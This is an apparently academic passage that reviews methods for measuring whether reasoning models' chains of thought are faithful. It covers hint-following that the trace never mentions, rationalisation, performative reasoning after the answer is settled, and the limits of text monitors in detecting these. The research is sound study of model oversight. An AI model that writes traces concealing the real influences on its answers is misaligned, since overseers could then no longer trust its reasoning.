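Du and colleagues measured the equivalent of the first column. They took 100 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing those in which the forum most clearly judged the author to be in the wrong. Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking mode on, judged each post twice, once with a prompt adding that an expert thinks the author is not in the wrong. The model sided with the author in 37 cases without this cue and in 95 with it.

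They then looked for consequential steps, those with a lasting effect of more than 10 points. The share of responses containing at least one fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it, and the share of steps that were consequential fell from 5.0% to 1.4%. The responses were similar in length, averaging about 19 steps without the cue and 16 with it. A gap of 43 points over 100 posts is far too large to be chance.

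The drop appeared both in the posts where the cue changed the model's answer and in those where its answer already matched the cue. In the five cases where the model did not follow the cue, the two conditions looked alike, but five cases are too few to support a conclusion. Du and colleagues suggest that a cue can often make the outcome of the reasoning nearly certain in advance.

Much of this drop follows from the starting values, since a step can barely raise a probability that is already close to 100%. The result shows that the cue settled the outcome early, but the model may still have needed the written steps to produce it.

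One of their examples also shows why a hint's influence needs to be measured separately from whether the model mentions it. Near the end of its trace, the model cites the expert's opinion and concludes that the answer would be B. A hint test based on such mentions would count this trace as faithful. But the cue had influenced the outcome long before the model mentioned it. The chance of answering B was close to 100% throughout, so the sentence about the expert had an advantage near zero.

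### Biased reasoning or rationalisation

There are two main explanations for a trace that follows a hint without mentioning it. Macar and colleagues favour what they call nudged reasoning. In this account, the model repeatedly chooses which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to backtrack, and the hint slightly biases each choice. The reasoning is biased, but it still produces the answer. The alternative is rationalisation, in which the model settles on the hinted answer first and then writes an argument for it. Macar and colleagues accept that their results partly reflect this too, since the hint encourages arguments for the hinted answer.

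If the reasoning is biased but real, correcting a bad step should change the answer, but if it is rationalisation, the model will reach the same answer by another argument as long as the hint remains. Macar and colleagues add that a monitor looking for a single lie may find none in reasoning nudged by a hint, because the bias is spread over the whole text.

They support their reading with a finding from earlier work by Chua and Evans that hints fail to change a model's answer more than 80% of the time. This shows that models don't adopt every suggestion, but it provides little evidence about the cases in which they did, and all the transplanted traces come from those cases. The failure rate also varies widely. In Young's tests, hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model, and in Du and colleagues' experiment the expert's opinion almost always prevailed.

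The gradual transplant curves don't settle the dispute either. A model that rationalises a hinted answer could still write text that gradually moves a copy of itself that hasn't seen the hint toward that answer. It would also be unlikely to write "Wait". The curves show the text's effect when the hint is absent, but with the hint present, the model might have given the same answer whatever the text contained. The hint and the argument may each be sufficient, in which case the answer is overdetermined.

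#### Swapping traces between prompts

A better test combines each prompt with the trace from the other. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* does this for traces that a judge model classified as not mentioning the hint. Let p(prompt, trace) be the probability of the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = p(hint, trace written without it) − p(no hint, trace written without it)

indirect effect = p(no hint, trace written with it) − p(no hint, trace written without it)

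A large direct effect means the hint changes the answer even when the reasoning doesn't favour the change, as rationalisation predicts. A large indirect effect means the reasoning written under the hint changes the answer on its own.

Zaman and Srivastava tested three small chat models on three sets of questions. With the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero in every case, but which effect was larger depended on the model and the questions. The direct effect was generally larger with an answer key in the metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger with black squares. They suggest that an explicit answer key makes the model more likely to justify an answer it already has, while a subtler pattern affects the answer through the reasoning.

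Qwen3-32B, the only model tested in thinking mode, behaved differently. With the metadata hint, its indirect effect was negative on both sets of questions, meaning that the traces it wrote under the hint made the hinted answer less likely once the hint was removed. The overall argument in those traces was therefore not what pushed the model towards the answer key.

The positive indirect effects are limited as evidence because the model can simply copy a conclusion stated in the trace. A trace that contains "so the answer is B" will raise the probability of B in any prompt, so a pure rationalisation that states its conclusion would have a large indirect effect. Cutting the trace before it first states an answer, as some of the cuts in transplant resampling do, would avoid this.

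The other problem is that the judge found only 31% of the traces that mentioned a hint, so some of the traces it labeled silent probably cite the professor openly. Such a trace could carry the hint into the unhinted prompt in plain words. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests using only traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held, but this test needs that restriction even more.

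#### What would separate the two explanations

Forcing the model to answer before it writes any reasoning would show whether the hint alone is enough to produce the hinted answer. If the model gives that answer 90% of the time both before reasoning and after a full trace, the trace doesn't raise the overall rate. If the rate is 30% without reasoning and 90% with it, the reasoning helps produce the hinted answer. The model might still revise an early answer as it reasons, so researchers also look in its activations for signs that it committed to an answer early.

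A researcher could test the role of a particular step by repairing an error in it. Suppose a trace reaches B through a false claim about a chemical reaction. The researcher could replace that claim with a correct one, ideally obtained by resampling, leave the hint in the prompt, and have the model continue. Biased reasoning predicts that the model will often move to the right answer, whereas rationalisation predicts that it will find another argument for B. Repeating the repair without the hint would show how often the model returns to B for unrelated reasons.

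Neither explanation is likely to hold for all hints, because the balance of direct and indirect effects varies so much. At least in small chat models, the effect of an unmentioned answer key seems closer to rationalisation, and that of a pattern of black squares closer to biased reasoning. There is still too little evidence to say which is more common in reasoning models with long traces.

### Names on a résumé

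Hint tests use influences that researchers invent. Macar and colleagues also studied a more ordinary influence, the name on a résumé. They asked Qwen3-8B to decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. They used four versions of each résumé that differed only in the applicant's name, which was stereotypically that of a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man. The traces almost never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason.

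For each of eight résumés, they first replaced names and pronouns in the traces with neutral words, so that the clusters wouldn't just separate "he" from "she". They then grouped similar sentences into clusters and used resampling to estimate each cluster's average effect, as described earlier. Sentences that mentioned something irrelevant to the job, such as the candidate being bilingual, often lowered the chance of an interview.

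Macar and colleagues compared the traces for Black women's names with those for white men's names. Sentence clusters that appeared more often for Black women tended to push the decision towards "yes" (r = .25, p = .004). This result uses resampling, so it links the name to sentences whose effect on the decision was measured. The link is weak, though, since a correlation of .25 accounts for about 6% of the variation between clusters.

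#### Where the 77.5% comes from

They also report that the sentences mediated 77.5% of the total effect of ethnicity and gender, on average. This figure comes from a regression on the traces as the model wrote them, and Macar and colleagues state that it doesn't use resampling. For each résumé, the regression has roughly this form:

y = c + d · x + Σᵢ βᵢbᵢ + error

y is 1 if the model offers an interview and 0 if it doesn't, and x is which of the two names the prompt contained. Each bᵢ is 1 if a sentence from cluster i appeared in the trace, and c is a constant. The coefficient d is the difference between the names that remains after controlling for the sentences. If one name gets 10 percentage points more interviews overall, and d is 2.25 points, the sentences account for 77.5% of the difference.

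The method description gives 32 clusters per résumé, but the regression has 16. The reported p-value for the correlation also fits 16. Across eight résumés, 16 clusters each (128 in total) would give a p-value of about .004, while 32 each (256 in total) would give less than .0001.

Reading the 77.5% as a causal share requires several assumptions. One holds by design, because the researchers chose the names, so nothing else explains the difference in decisions between names. Another is that, for a given name, nothing else affects both whether a sentence appears and what the model decides. This is almost certainly false in a reasoning trace, because the model wrote the sentences itself and the earlier text affects both.

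Suppose the name changes how the model describes the candidate's experience, that description determines the decision, and the model then writes "Overall, this is a weak fit" in every trace that ends in a rejection. If the regression includes that remark, d falls to zero and the remark appears to mediate 100% of the effect, although it had no effect on the decision. "Therefore, the answer is no", from the same study, is a real example of such a remark. Any of the 16 clusters made up of concluding remarks would inflate the mediated share.

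The regression also assumes that a sentence has the same effect for both names. This assumption would fail if "overqualified" counted more heavily against one candidate than the other. Recording only whether a cluster appears ignores how often and in what order its sentences occur, and a cluster that mixes different claims measures each of them poorly. These errors could hide some real mediation, so the true share could be above or below 77.5%.

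The average may also be unstable. The mediation was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. If the average is a mean of eight percentages, a résumé on which the name made little difference could distort it, because its percentage is calculated by dividing by a number close to zero.

The figure is better read as showing that the kinds of sentence in a trace predict most of the difference in decisions between the two names. To estimate how much of that difference the text causes, a researcher could transplant traces here too. The researcher would take a trace written for one name, change any names and pronouns to match the other, and have the model continue it in the other name's prompt. Cutting each trace before it first states a decision would keep the model from simply copying that decision.

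## Evidence from the model's activations and weights

When nearly all rollouts from an early point in a trace end in the same answer, the model may already have that answer, or it may reliably work it out later. The text often doesn't show which, because a model can compute an answer in its hidden states without writing it down. Researchers with access to the weights can look for the answer in the hidden states. They can also calculate how sensitive later text is to an earlier step, or change the information stored in the model.

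### Reading an answer from hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states while leaving the model itself unchanged. For a multiple-choice question, the simplest probe takes the hidden state h of one token and calculates the probability of each option k:

P(k) = exp(wₖ · h + bₖ) / Σₘ exp(wₘ · h + bₘ)

Training sets the vectors w and the constants b. If the probe then predicts the model's final answers to new questions, the hidden states must contain information related to those answers.

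In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of probe performed near chance at most points in a trace, probably because no single token reliably holds the answer. They instead used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and classifies the weighted combination. They trained it on traces cut at random points so that it would work on partial traces of any length.

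A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, and it can also learn to make inferences that the model hasn't made. Suppose the hidden states only record the wording of the question and its options. A probe trained on thousands of questions might learn that the longest option is usually right, and so predict the answer before the model has worked anything out. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* reports that probes trained to recognise important reasoning steps performed better than chance even on the activations of a network with random weights, which had learned nothing.

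To show that a model uses some information, a researcher has to change the model's hidden states and see its behaviour change. Anthropic did this when it strengthened the desperation pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A weaker check is to make the model answer immediately and see whether it can still act on the information.

### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues made that check by comparing three ways of predicting the final answer from the beginning of a trace: the probe, forced answering, and a text monitor. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and output either the option the trace had reached or "N/A". They tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

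On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor became accurate only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at broadly similar rates. Boppana and colleagues calculated how much faster the monitor's accuracy rose than that of each of the other two methods. If all three methods end near 100% accuracy, this difference roughly reflects how far the probe or the forced answers led the monitor at the start.

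| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answers compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference between easy and hard questions is large for DeepSeek-R1 but much smaller for GPT-OSS-120B. How early the answer can be decoded also depends on model size. On MMLU, the final answer could be decoded from the start of DeepSeek-R1's traces, but for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs, decoding accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace.

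Forced answers come from the model's own computation, so their accuracy on MMLU shows that the model, and not just the probe, could use the information. The model often had the answer before it wrote anything, which supports and helps explain the resampling result that most steps on easy problems change little. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek-R1 could rarely answer at the start. If rollouts from the start of such a question nearly always agreed, it would be because the model reliably works out the answer as it reasons.

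Boppana and colleagues call a trace performative when the model is already confident in its answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. In one example, the model was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. Before the first step, the probe assigned more than 90% confidence to the eventual answer. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

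However, a gap between probe and monitor does not by itself show that the reasoning is performative. The monitor had to report only a conclusion that the trace had reached, so any trace that goes through every option before choosing one will produce a gap. Someone who is fairly sure of B may still check the other options in good faith, and may change their answer as a result. In a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in one option reached 90% after the trace had covered all of them. At step 38, a difference between Python 2 and Python 3 came up in the trace, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. A researcher who had treated 90% confidence as the end of the reasoning would have missed the step that changed the answer.

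Such reversals are uncommon enough that stopping early usually does little harm. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 at 95% probe confidence on MMLU and took the probe's answer, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% and also kept 97%. (Their abstract instead gives savings of up to 80% and 30%.)

Boppana and colleagues also asked whether apparent changes of mind are real. They used Gemini to label every step in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in the 215 of 522 MMLU traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, and 4.5% in the other traces. They write in their abstract that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief, but a ratio of about two to one doesn't support that. If all the traces had the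 same number of steps, nearly a quarter of the apparent changes of mind would be in the confident ones.

The probes also don't show which change of mind mattered. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a 20-point shift in the probe's output as it did elsewhere, but this wasn't true on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS-120B tended to reconsider in its text before the shift. The pattern also depended on how many steps were counted and how large a shift was required. These results are compatible with the resampling finding that expressions of doubt often matter, but they can't confirm that any particular "Wait" did.

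### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point in each trace where the answer becomes stable. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on MATH, AIME, ZebraLogic and GPQA-Diamond. Their method uses forced answers:

1. Force an answer after each sentence, and record the model's confidence pᵢ, which is the probability it gives to the first token of that answer.
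2. Find the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, and call it the commitment boundary.

Every trace has a largest rise in confidence, so finding one proves nothing, but its size is better evidence. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. In every trace analysed, on all four sets of problems, the model's confidence after the boundary also stayed closer to its final value than to its starting value.

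Gemma often reached the boundary after only 13% to 23% of the tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%, so a large part of the text came after it. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the task, which seems to conflict with Boppana and colleagues' result. This may be because Scalena and colleagues excluded all traces for problems the model could solve without reasoning, and those easy problems are where Boppana and colleagues found the answer at the start of the trace.

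The boundary marks where the answer becomes available, which may be after the outcome is decided. In the tank problem, forced answers change abruptly at the calculation in step 3, so step 3 is the boundary, but the rollouts had already shifted at the reminder in step 2. These results are consistent unless one assumes that the boundary causes the answer. A sudden boundary is also compatible with Du and colleagues' finding that a thinking model usually reached its wrong answers gradually, because they measured rollouts.

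#### Changing the text on either side

To test whether the later text matters, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by 1 to 5 and made the model answer again. The table gives the share of runs in which the answer stayed the same.

| Numbers changed | Changes after the boundary, whole trace kept | Changes before the boundary, later text removed |
|---|---|---|
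| 20% | 95% | 61% |
| 50% | 72% | 27% |

The comparison is biased toward their conclusion. The model could still see the intact reasoning that had produced the answer when they changed the later numbers, but when they changed the earlier ones, they also removed the later text, which might have let the model recover. A fairer test would change the earlier numbers and keep the later text.

Changing half the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs (left-hand column), so the model does read this text and can follow it to a different answer. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it. Their results fit the narrower claim that this text normally agrees with the answer and so leaves it unchanged.

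They can also identify the boundary only in hindsight, because a model is often confident in an answer that it later abandons, which they call a mid-guess. Suppose 100 traces of the tank problem reach the wrong answer, 100 litres, and then check it. In 30 traces, the model finds the mistake during the check and changes its answer to 120, so "100 litres" was a mid-guess. In the other 70, the model misses the mistake, and the same kind of check counts as epiphenomenal even though it gave the model a 30% chance of correcting itself. Measuring that chance requires rollouts from before the check.

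Words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often after the boundary as before it, so a reader can't use them to tell whether the answer is still undecided.

A step that can't change the answer may still change what the model writes next. If the check in step 4 of the tank problem ended with "Let me redo this with fractions", the model would write several more sentences because of it. Resampling would reveal this influence on the later steps, but forcing answers would not. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the later text may also affect the model's confidence or its replies to follow-up questions.

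Probes were trained to recognise from the hidden states when the model had reached its final answer. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH, stopping at the first positive reading saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five consecutive positive readings saved 26% and kept 98%. But the probes were trained on labels derived from forced answers, so they aren't an independent check on when the model reached its answer. They also weren't compared with a classifier that reads only the text, so it is unclear how much they rely on anything beyond phrases that announce a result.

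### Gradients between steps

Forced answers score a step by its effect on the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important* also estimates how strongly each step influences every later one. For an earlier step i and a later step j, the influence is

I(i, j) = ‖ ∂(Σ Pₜ) / ∂Eᵢ ‖

where the sum covers the probabilities Pₜ of all the tokens in step j, and Eᵢ contains the input vectors of the tokens in step i. The gradient measures how much those probabilities would change if someone altered the input vectors very slightly. Like attention suppression, it keeps the written text fixed but includes influence that passes through the hidden states of the steps in between.

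A gradient measures the effect of very small changes, so it can miss a strong dependence. The slope of a token's probability p with respect to its logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999. In the tank problem, the model may be almost certain to copy "180" from step 1 into step 3. The gradient would then be close to zero, even though deleting step 1 would make the model much less likely to write "180".

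The researchers used these scores to look for a small set of steps that was enough to produce the correct answer. They tested five reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and HARP, and kept only problems that the models solved with reasoning but rarely without it. They removed sentences that gave away the answer by themselves, and cut each trace at the earliest point from which the model could answer. They then worked backwards from the last remaining step, kept the steps that influenced it directly or through others, and tried removing those one at a time, starting with the least influential. They left a step out if at least four of five sampled answers were still correct without it and the remaining text was fairly probable as a response to the question.

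The baselines were a random ranking of the steps and a ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro based on the text. The table gives the average share of steps left across the five models.

| How the steps were ranked | HARP | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 26.2% | 24.4% |
| At random | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| By Gemini, from the text | 38.0% | 36.9% |

About a quarter of the steps were therefore enough. This confirms Zhao and colleagues' finding, from removing low-scoring steps, that a model answering from a finished trace can do without much of it. It also shows a limitation of attributions based on deleting one step at a time, which miss redundancy between steps.

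The gradients themselves contributed little, however. Ranking by gradient beat random ranking in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem set, by 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points, and lost by 2.2 points for OLMo-3 on HARP. Nearly all the reduction came from trying removals and keeping those that did no harm. Since random orders lead to sets almost as small, many different sets may be enough, and a step's place in one of them doesn't make it uniquely important. The sizes can't confirm this, because they don't show whether the sets overlap. Random ranking also did better than Gemini's ranking in all ten combinations, which is a reason to be cautious about choosing important steps by reading them.

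### Predicting which steps matter

The researchers then trained probes to distinguish the steps in the final set from those they had discarded at the start for having too little influence. The probes were 80% to 84% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Their predictions are based on a step's activations, which are computed before the model writes anything that depends on that step. Removing the earlier context made the probes considerably less accurate. Gemini, classifying the steps from their text without training for the task, was right at most 60% of the time.

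These figures are somewhat inflated. The researchers left out moderately important steps, which are the hardest to classify, and reported each probe's best accuracy on the evaluation data during training. They also split the data by step rather than by problem, so the probe may have trained on other steps from the traces used to evaluate it.

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important*, probes predicted importance as well from the activations of a different model reading the finished trace as from those of the model that wrote it. This result counts against the paper's conclusion that activations hold information about importance that the tokens lack. The second model had only the text, so a capable enough reader must be able to recover the information from it. Gemini may have done poorly because it was not trained on the task.

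Training doesn't always help, though. Du and colleagues finetuned language models to predict each step's self-advantage from the text. In traces with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of the steps these models ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the limit of about 61% that noise in the rollouts allows. In traces with correct answers, only 8% to 16% of the top-ranked steps were consequential, although the limit was 72%. Du and colleagues suggest that the traces with wrong answers may have been easier partly because a consequential step there often just states the final answer.

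The different targets probably explain much of the gap between the two studies. A finished solution may not work without a calculation that the model always writes, even though that calculation has a self-advantage of zero. The probes therefore offer some support for attributions based on removing text, but none for claims that a step changed the rollouts' final answers.

### Unlearning a step

Deleting a sentence from a trace doesn't remove the knowledge behind it. Suppose a model has to choose which of four objects conducts electricity, and its trace includes "Metals conduct electricity." If a researcher deletes that sentence, the model still knows the fact and can still choose the copper wire. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, try to remove the knowledge itself:

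1. Have the model write a trace, and pick one sentence.
2. Finetune the model so that the content words of that sentence become less likely, with a penalty for changing its predictions on sentences from other traces. Change only the part of each layer that researchers believe stores facts.
3. Ask the original question again and have the model answer without any written reasoning.
4. Record how far the probability of the original answer falls, and repeat with a fresh copy of the model for each of the other sentences.

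A fall suggests that the model relies on the knowledge in the sentence even without writing it out. This is evidence that the trace reflects something real, but not that writing the sentence helped. In the electricity example, the sentence may score zero under deletion and high under unlearning, and both scores would be right. The opposite holds for "180 litres remain" in the tank problem. The later steps depend on that sentence, but unlearning has little to remove because the model computed the number for this problem and had not stored it.

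Tutek and colleagues tested four chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Unlearning at least one sentence changed the answer in 22% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and question set. Inserting a mistake into the written trace, as Lanham and colleagues did, changed the answer in 16% to 65% of cases. Unlearning had the larger effect in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, so tests that edit only the text may miss cases where the reasoning matches what the model relies on.

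That conclusion depends on how precisely the method removes one piece of knowledge. The edited models kept their answers to about 95% to 99% of other questions from the same set, and their accuracy on MMLU hardly changed. These results rule out general damage, but not damage to everything the model knows about the topic. Tutek and colleagues found that stronger unlearning changed more answers (r = .935) and took this as a sign that the traces were faithful, but damage to nearby knowledge would produce the same correlation. Comparing these results with equally strong unlearning of a sentence that is on the same topic but irrelevant to the answer would separate the two explanations.

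The edited models also wrote new traces, and in 67% to 94% of the cases checked, the new trace supported a different answer. But the check covered only cases where the model's answer had already changed both with and without written reasoning, so a coherent trace would be expected to support the new answer.

Participants' ratings of how strongly a sentence supported the answer correlated only weakly with the unlearning scores (.15). Excluding sentences whose removal had made the answer more likely raised the correlation to .27.

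The test applies only when a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. Otherwise, the original model's direct answer would differ from the one the trace was meant to explain. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* keeps this restriction when it applies the test to traces that follow a hint without mentioning it, so it covers only cases where the hint already produces the answer without written reasoning. The test therefore excludes problems that a model can solve only by writing out its steps, which are the problems where those steps matter most.

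## Where the methods agree and where they conflict

Deletion, unlearning and resampling can give the same sentence very different scores without any of the scores being wrong. But if methods with different weaknesses consistently picked out the same steps, that would be evidence for all of them. Bogdan and colleagues made this comparison on their 20 mathematics traces and found what they call a surprising degree of shared structure, though the correlations they report are small.

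### How large the correlations are

They calculated Spearman's correlation separately for each trace and averaged the results. The correlation is 1 when two scores put the sentences in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

| Scores compared | Mean correlation | 95% confidence interval | Traces with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling, by sentence | .22 | .17 to .30 | 18 of 20 |
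| Receiver-head attention and suppression, by sentence | .19 | .10 to .28 | not given |
| Suppression and resampling, by pair of sentences | .20 | .12 to .27 | 19 of 20 |
| The same, for pairs fewer than five sentences apart | .34 | .27 to .40 | not given |

The sentence-level comparisons used each sentence's average effect on all later sentences except the nearest four. They ignored the sign of the resampling effects, so a sentence that made a later one less likely still counted as influential.

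Two scores with a correlation of about .2 can disagree a lot. Suppose a trace has 100 sentences and both scores roughly follow a bell curve. The ten sentences that receive the most attention would then include about two of the ten with the largest resampling effects, compared with one for a random choice. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that receiver-head scores may be useful because they take so little computation. But a researcher who used them to pick 20 of the 100 sentences for resampling would find only about a third of the ten most influential ones.

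In a project on invented criminal cases, JeaniceK and colleagues found a correlation of .23 between resampling importance and a plain average of attention, without selecting heads. They used Pearson's correlation and a different task, so the figure isn't directly comparable with .22. Still, the similar values make it unclear whether selecting receiver heads improves the scores at all.

### What the agreement is evidence for

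Positive correlations in 19 of 20 traces are very unlikely to be chance, even though the traces come in pairs from only ten problems. The two scores must have something in common, but it may not be the importance of the steps.

Distance is the simplest candidate explanation for the correlation between the two methods' scores. By either method, a sentence usually affects the next few sentences more than those far away. If each score correlated with closeness at .45 and the two had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at .45 × .45, or about .20. Bogdan and colleagues don't report how strongly either matrix depends on distance.

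They suggest the correlation is higher for nearby sentences because resampling mostly measures direct effects there. But distance within that group still varies from one to four sentences, and effects tend to fall most steeply over that range, so distance could also explain the higher correlation. Leaving out the four nearest sentences, as they did for the comparisons by sentence, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

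Repeated wording can also raise both scores. JeaniceK and colleagues found that deleting sentence 3 of one legal trace strongly affected the predictions for sentence 19. Both sentences contain "The prosecution says" and "the threshold", and the researchers suspect that the link comes from attention heads that copy repeated phrases. Bogdan and colleagues' printed formula for resampling includes the step itself among the sentences that can match a later one, so a step that resembles the later sentence gets credit for producing it.

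Sampling noise works in the opposite direction. Suppression scores involve no random sampling, but resampling scores do, and noise in either score lowers the correlation:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here is the correlation between resampling scores from two independent sets of rollouts. If reliability were .5, an observed correlation of .20 would imply a true correlation of about .28. For the true correlation to be .8, reliability would have to be about .06, which would make the resampling scores almost pure noise. Correlating scores from two halves of the existing rollouts would give a good estimate of the actual reliability.

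The scores should differ even without noise, because they measure different effects. In the tank problem, the calculation that 180 litres remain gets a high score when a researcher blocks it and a score of zero when the model regenerates it. The scores from two perfect methods could therefore have a low or even negative correlation.

Bogdan and colleagues call the correlations substantial given the noise and the differences in what the methods measure. Both factors could explain a low correlation, but they could explain one of .05 just as well. To validate suppression, a researcher would need to predict how large the correlation should be if the method works and how large it would be if the method only tracks distance. Bogdan and colleagues also introduce the comparison as a check on suppression but conclude that it supports resampling, which leaves unclear which method the result supports.

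Closely related methods agree more easily. In an appendix to *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, the researchers replaced their gradient scores with two other kinds and found similarly small sets of sufficient steps. The result therefore doesn't depend on one formula, but all three scores use gradients and may miss the same dependences. Sets of similar size may also contain different steps.

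JeaniceK and colleagues saw very little overlap between the sentences that scored highly on different measures, in contrast to the "high correlations" in the original paper. They judged the overlap by eye and used an 8-billion-parameter model for deletion but a 70-billion-parameter model for resampling. The two findings may not conflict, because most people would see very little overlap between two top-ten lists that share two sentences.

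### Which kinds of step rank highest

The methods also disagree about which kinds of step matter most. The table lists the leading kinds in each analysis.

| Measure | Model and task | Leading kinds of step |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answering | DeepSeek 14B, mathematics | Calculations |
| Receiver-head attention | DeepSeek 14B, mathematics | Plans, doubts, self-checks |
| Counterfactual importance | DeepSeek 14B, mathematics | Plans, doubts |
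| Consequential steps, correct answers | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking off, mathematics | Doubts, self-checks |
| Consequential steps, correct answers | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking on, mathematics | Calculations, doubts |
| Consequential steps, wrong answers | Qwen3-1.7B, either mode, mathematics | Statements of the final answer |
| Resampling | Llama 70B, invented criminal cases | Recalled facts |

Only the first three rows differ in method alone, because Bogdan and colleagues applied all three measures to the same traces. The reversal between forced answering and counterfactual importance therefore comes from the methods, as we would expect from the tank problem.

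The methods also conflict, less obviously, on self-checks. Receiver heads attend to these sentences strongly, but their counterfactual importance is relatively low. Most self-checks come in the second half of a trace, when the answer may already be settled, whereas sentences that set up the problem come near the start and score moderately high. Position may therefore explain some of the apparent difference between kinds of step, and a fair comparison would match steps by how far into the trace they occur.

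Du and colleagues also changed nearly everything else. They used a smaller model and longer steps, had a different model label the steps, and counted consequential steps instead of averaging KL divergences. A kind of step that has many small effects can rank high by average KL divergence but low by the number of consequential steps.

Longer steps can change a ranking even if the model behaves identically. In the tank problem, the reminder has an advantage of 0.35 and the calculation after it has 0.03. If the model writes both in one paragraph, that paragraph has an advantage of 0.38, and a labelling model may well label it a calculation because it contains "180 − 60 = 120". The reminder then no longer appears in the ranking as a plan, and the calculation ranks first.

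Some of Du and colleagues' own comparisons vary fewer factors. The rankings were roughly stable across Qwen models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the harder problem sets, so size probably matters little within that range. The choice of problems matters more. For correct answers with thinking mode on, doubts ranked first on both sets of AIME competition problems and calculations ranked first on the GSM8K school problems, a difference hidden by averaging over the three sets.

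Statements of the final answer rank lowest in Bogdan and colleagues' traces and highest in Du and colleagues' wrong answers. Both results can be right, because such a statement changes nothing when it repeats a settled answer but a great deal when the model makes up the answer in that sentence. Du and colleagues think the model often makes up answers this way when thinking mode is off. The low ranking is also based on only about 20 sentences, or 0.7% of those in Bogdan and colleagues' traces.

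JeaniceK and colleagues suggest that recalled facts ranked highest in their legal cases because a verdict requires a model to combine many pieces of evidence. That is plausible, but they tested only 18 cases with the larger model, and they report that the traces contain a lot of fact retrieval. If they counted how many of the important sentences were recalled facts, recalled facts could rank highest because they are common, even if each one matters no more than other sentences.

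Researchers could settle much of this with little effort by applying every measure to the same set of rollouts. Bogdan and colleagues' rollouts already contain the data needed to calculate advantages, and a researcher could merge their sentences into paragraphs to see how the ranking changes.

### The trace about 66666

Bogdan and colleagues also compare the methods on a single trace, about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary without its leading zero, and the other four digits take four binary digits each. Counting four for every digit gives 20, which wrongly includes the leading zero.

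The model begins the decimal conversion at sentence 13 and gets 19 bits in sentence 41, because 419,430 lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹. It then flags the conflict with its earlier answer of 20, repeats the conversion, and suggests in sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count.

| Method | What it picks out | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Sentence 13 | Writing it raises the chance of a correct answer |
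| Receiver heads | Sentences such as 20, 34, 42, 46, 59 and 64 | Later text attends to them |
| Suppression | 12 → 43, 43 → 65, 12 → 66, 32 → 46, 32 → 59 | Hiding the earlier sentence changes the predictions for the later one |

Sentence 13 has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Five of the alternatives the model wrote at that point show how hard its importance would be to guess from the text. One began by noting that 6 is 0110 in binary, the fact that explains the answer, but ended in a wrong answer. Two that began by trying to convert the number, one to decimal and one step by step, ended in correct answers. Each alternative is a single rollout, so these results don't show how often each opening leads to a correct answer.

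In their abstract, Bogdan and colleagues describe the case study as "showing converging patterns across methods", and they note that many sentences identified by suppression also receive high attention. Sentences 46 and 59 are on both lists, but for different reasons. They are on the receiver-head list because later sentences attend to them, and on the suppression list because they depend on an earlier sentence. The five suppression links start from sentences 12, 32 and 43, none of which is on the receiver-head list. Sentence 13 is on neither list.

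Together, the three methods describe this trace more usefully than any one of them does alone, but they don't confirm one another. Resampling identifies the turning point, receiver heads divide the trace into stretches of work, and suppression links the doubts to what they are about.

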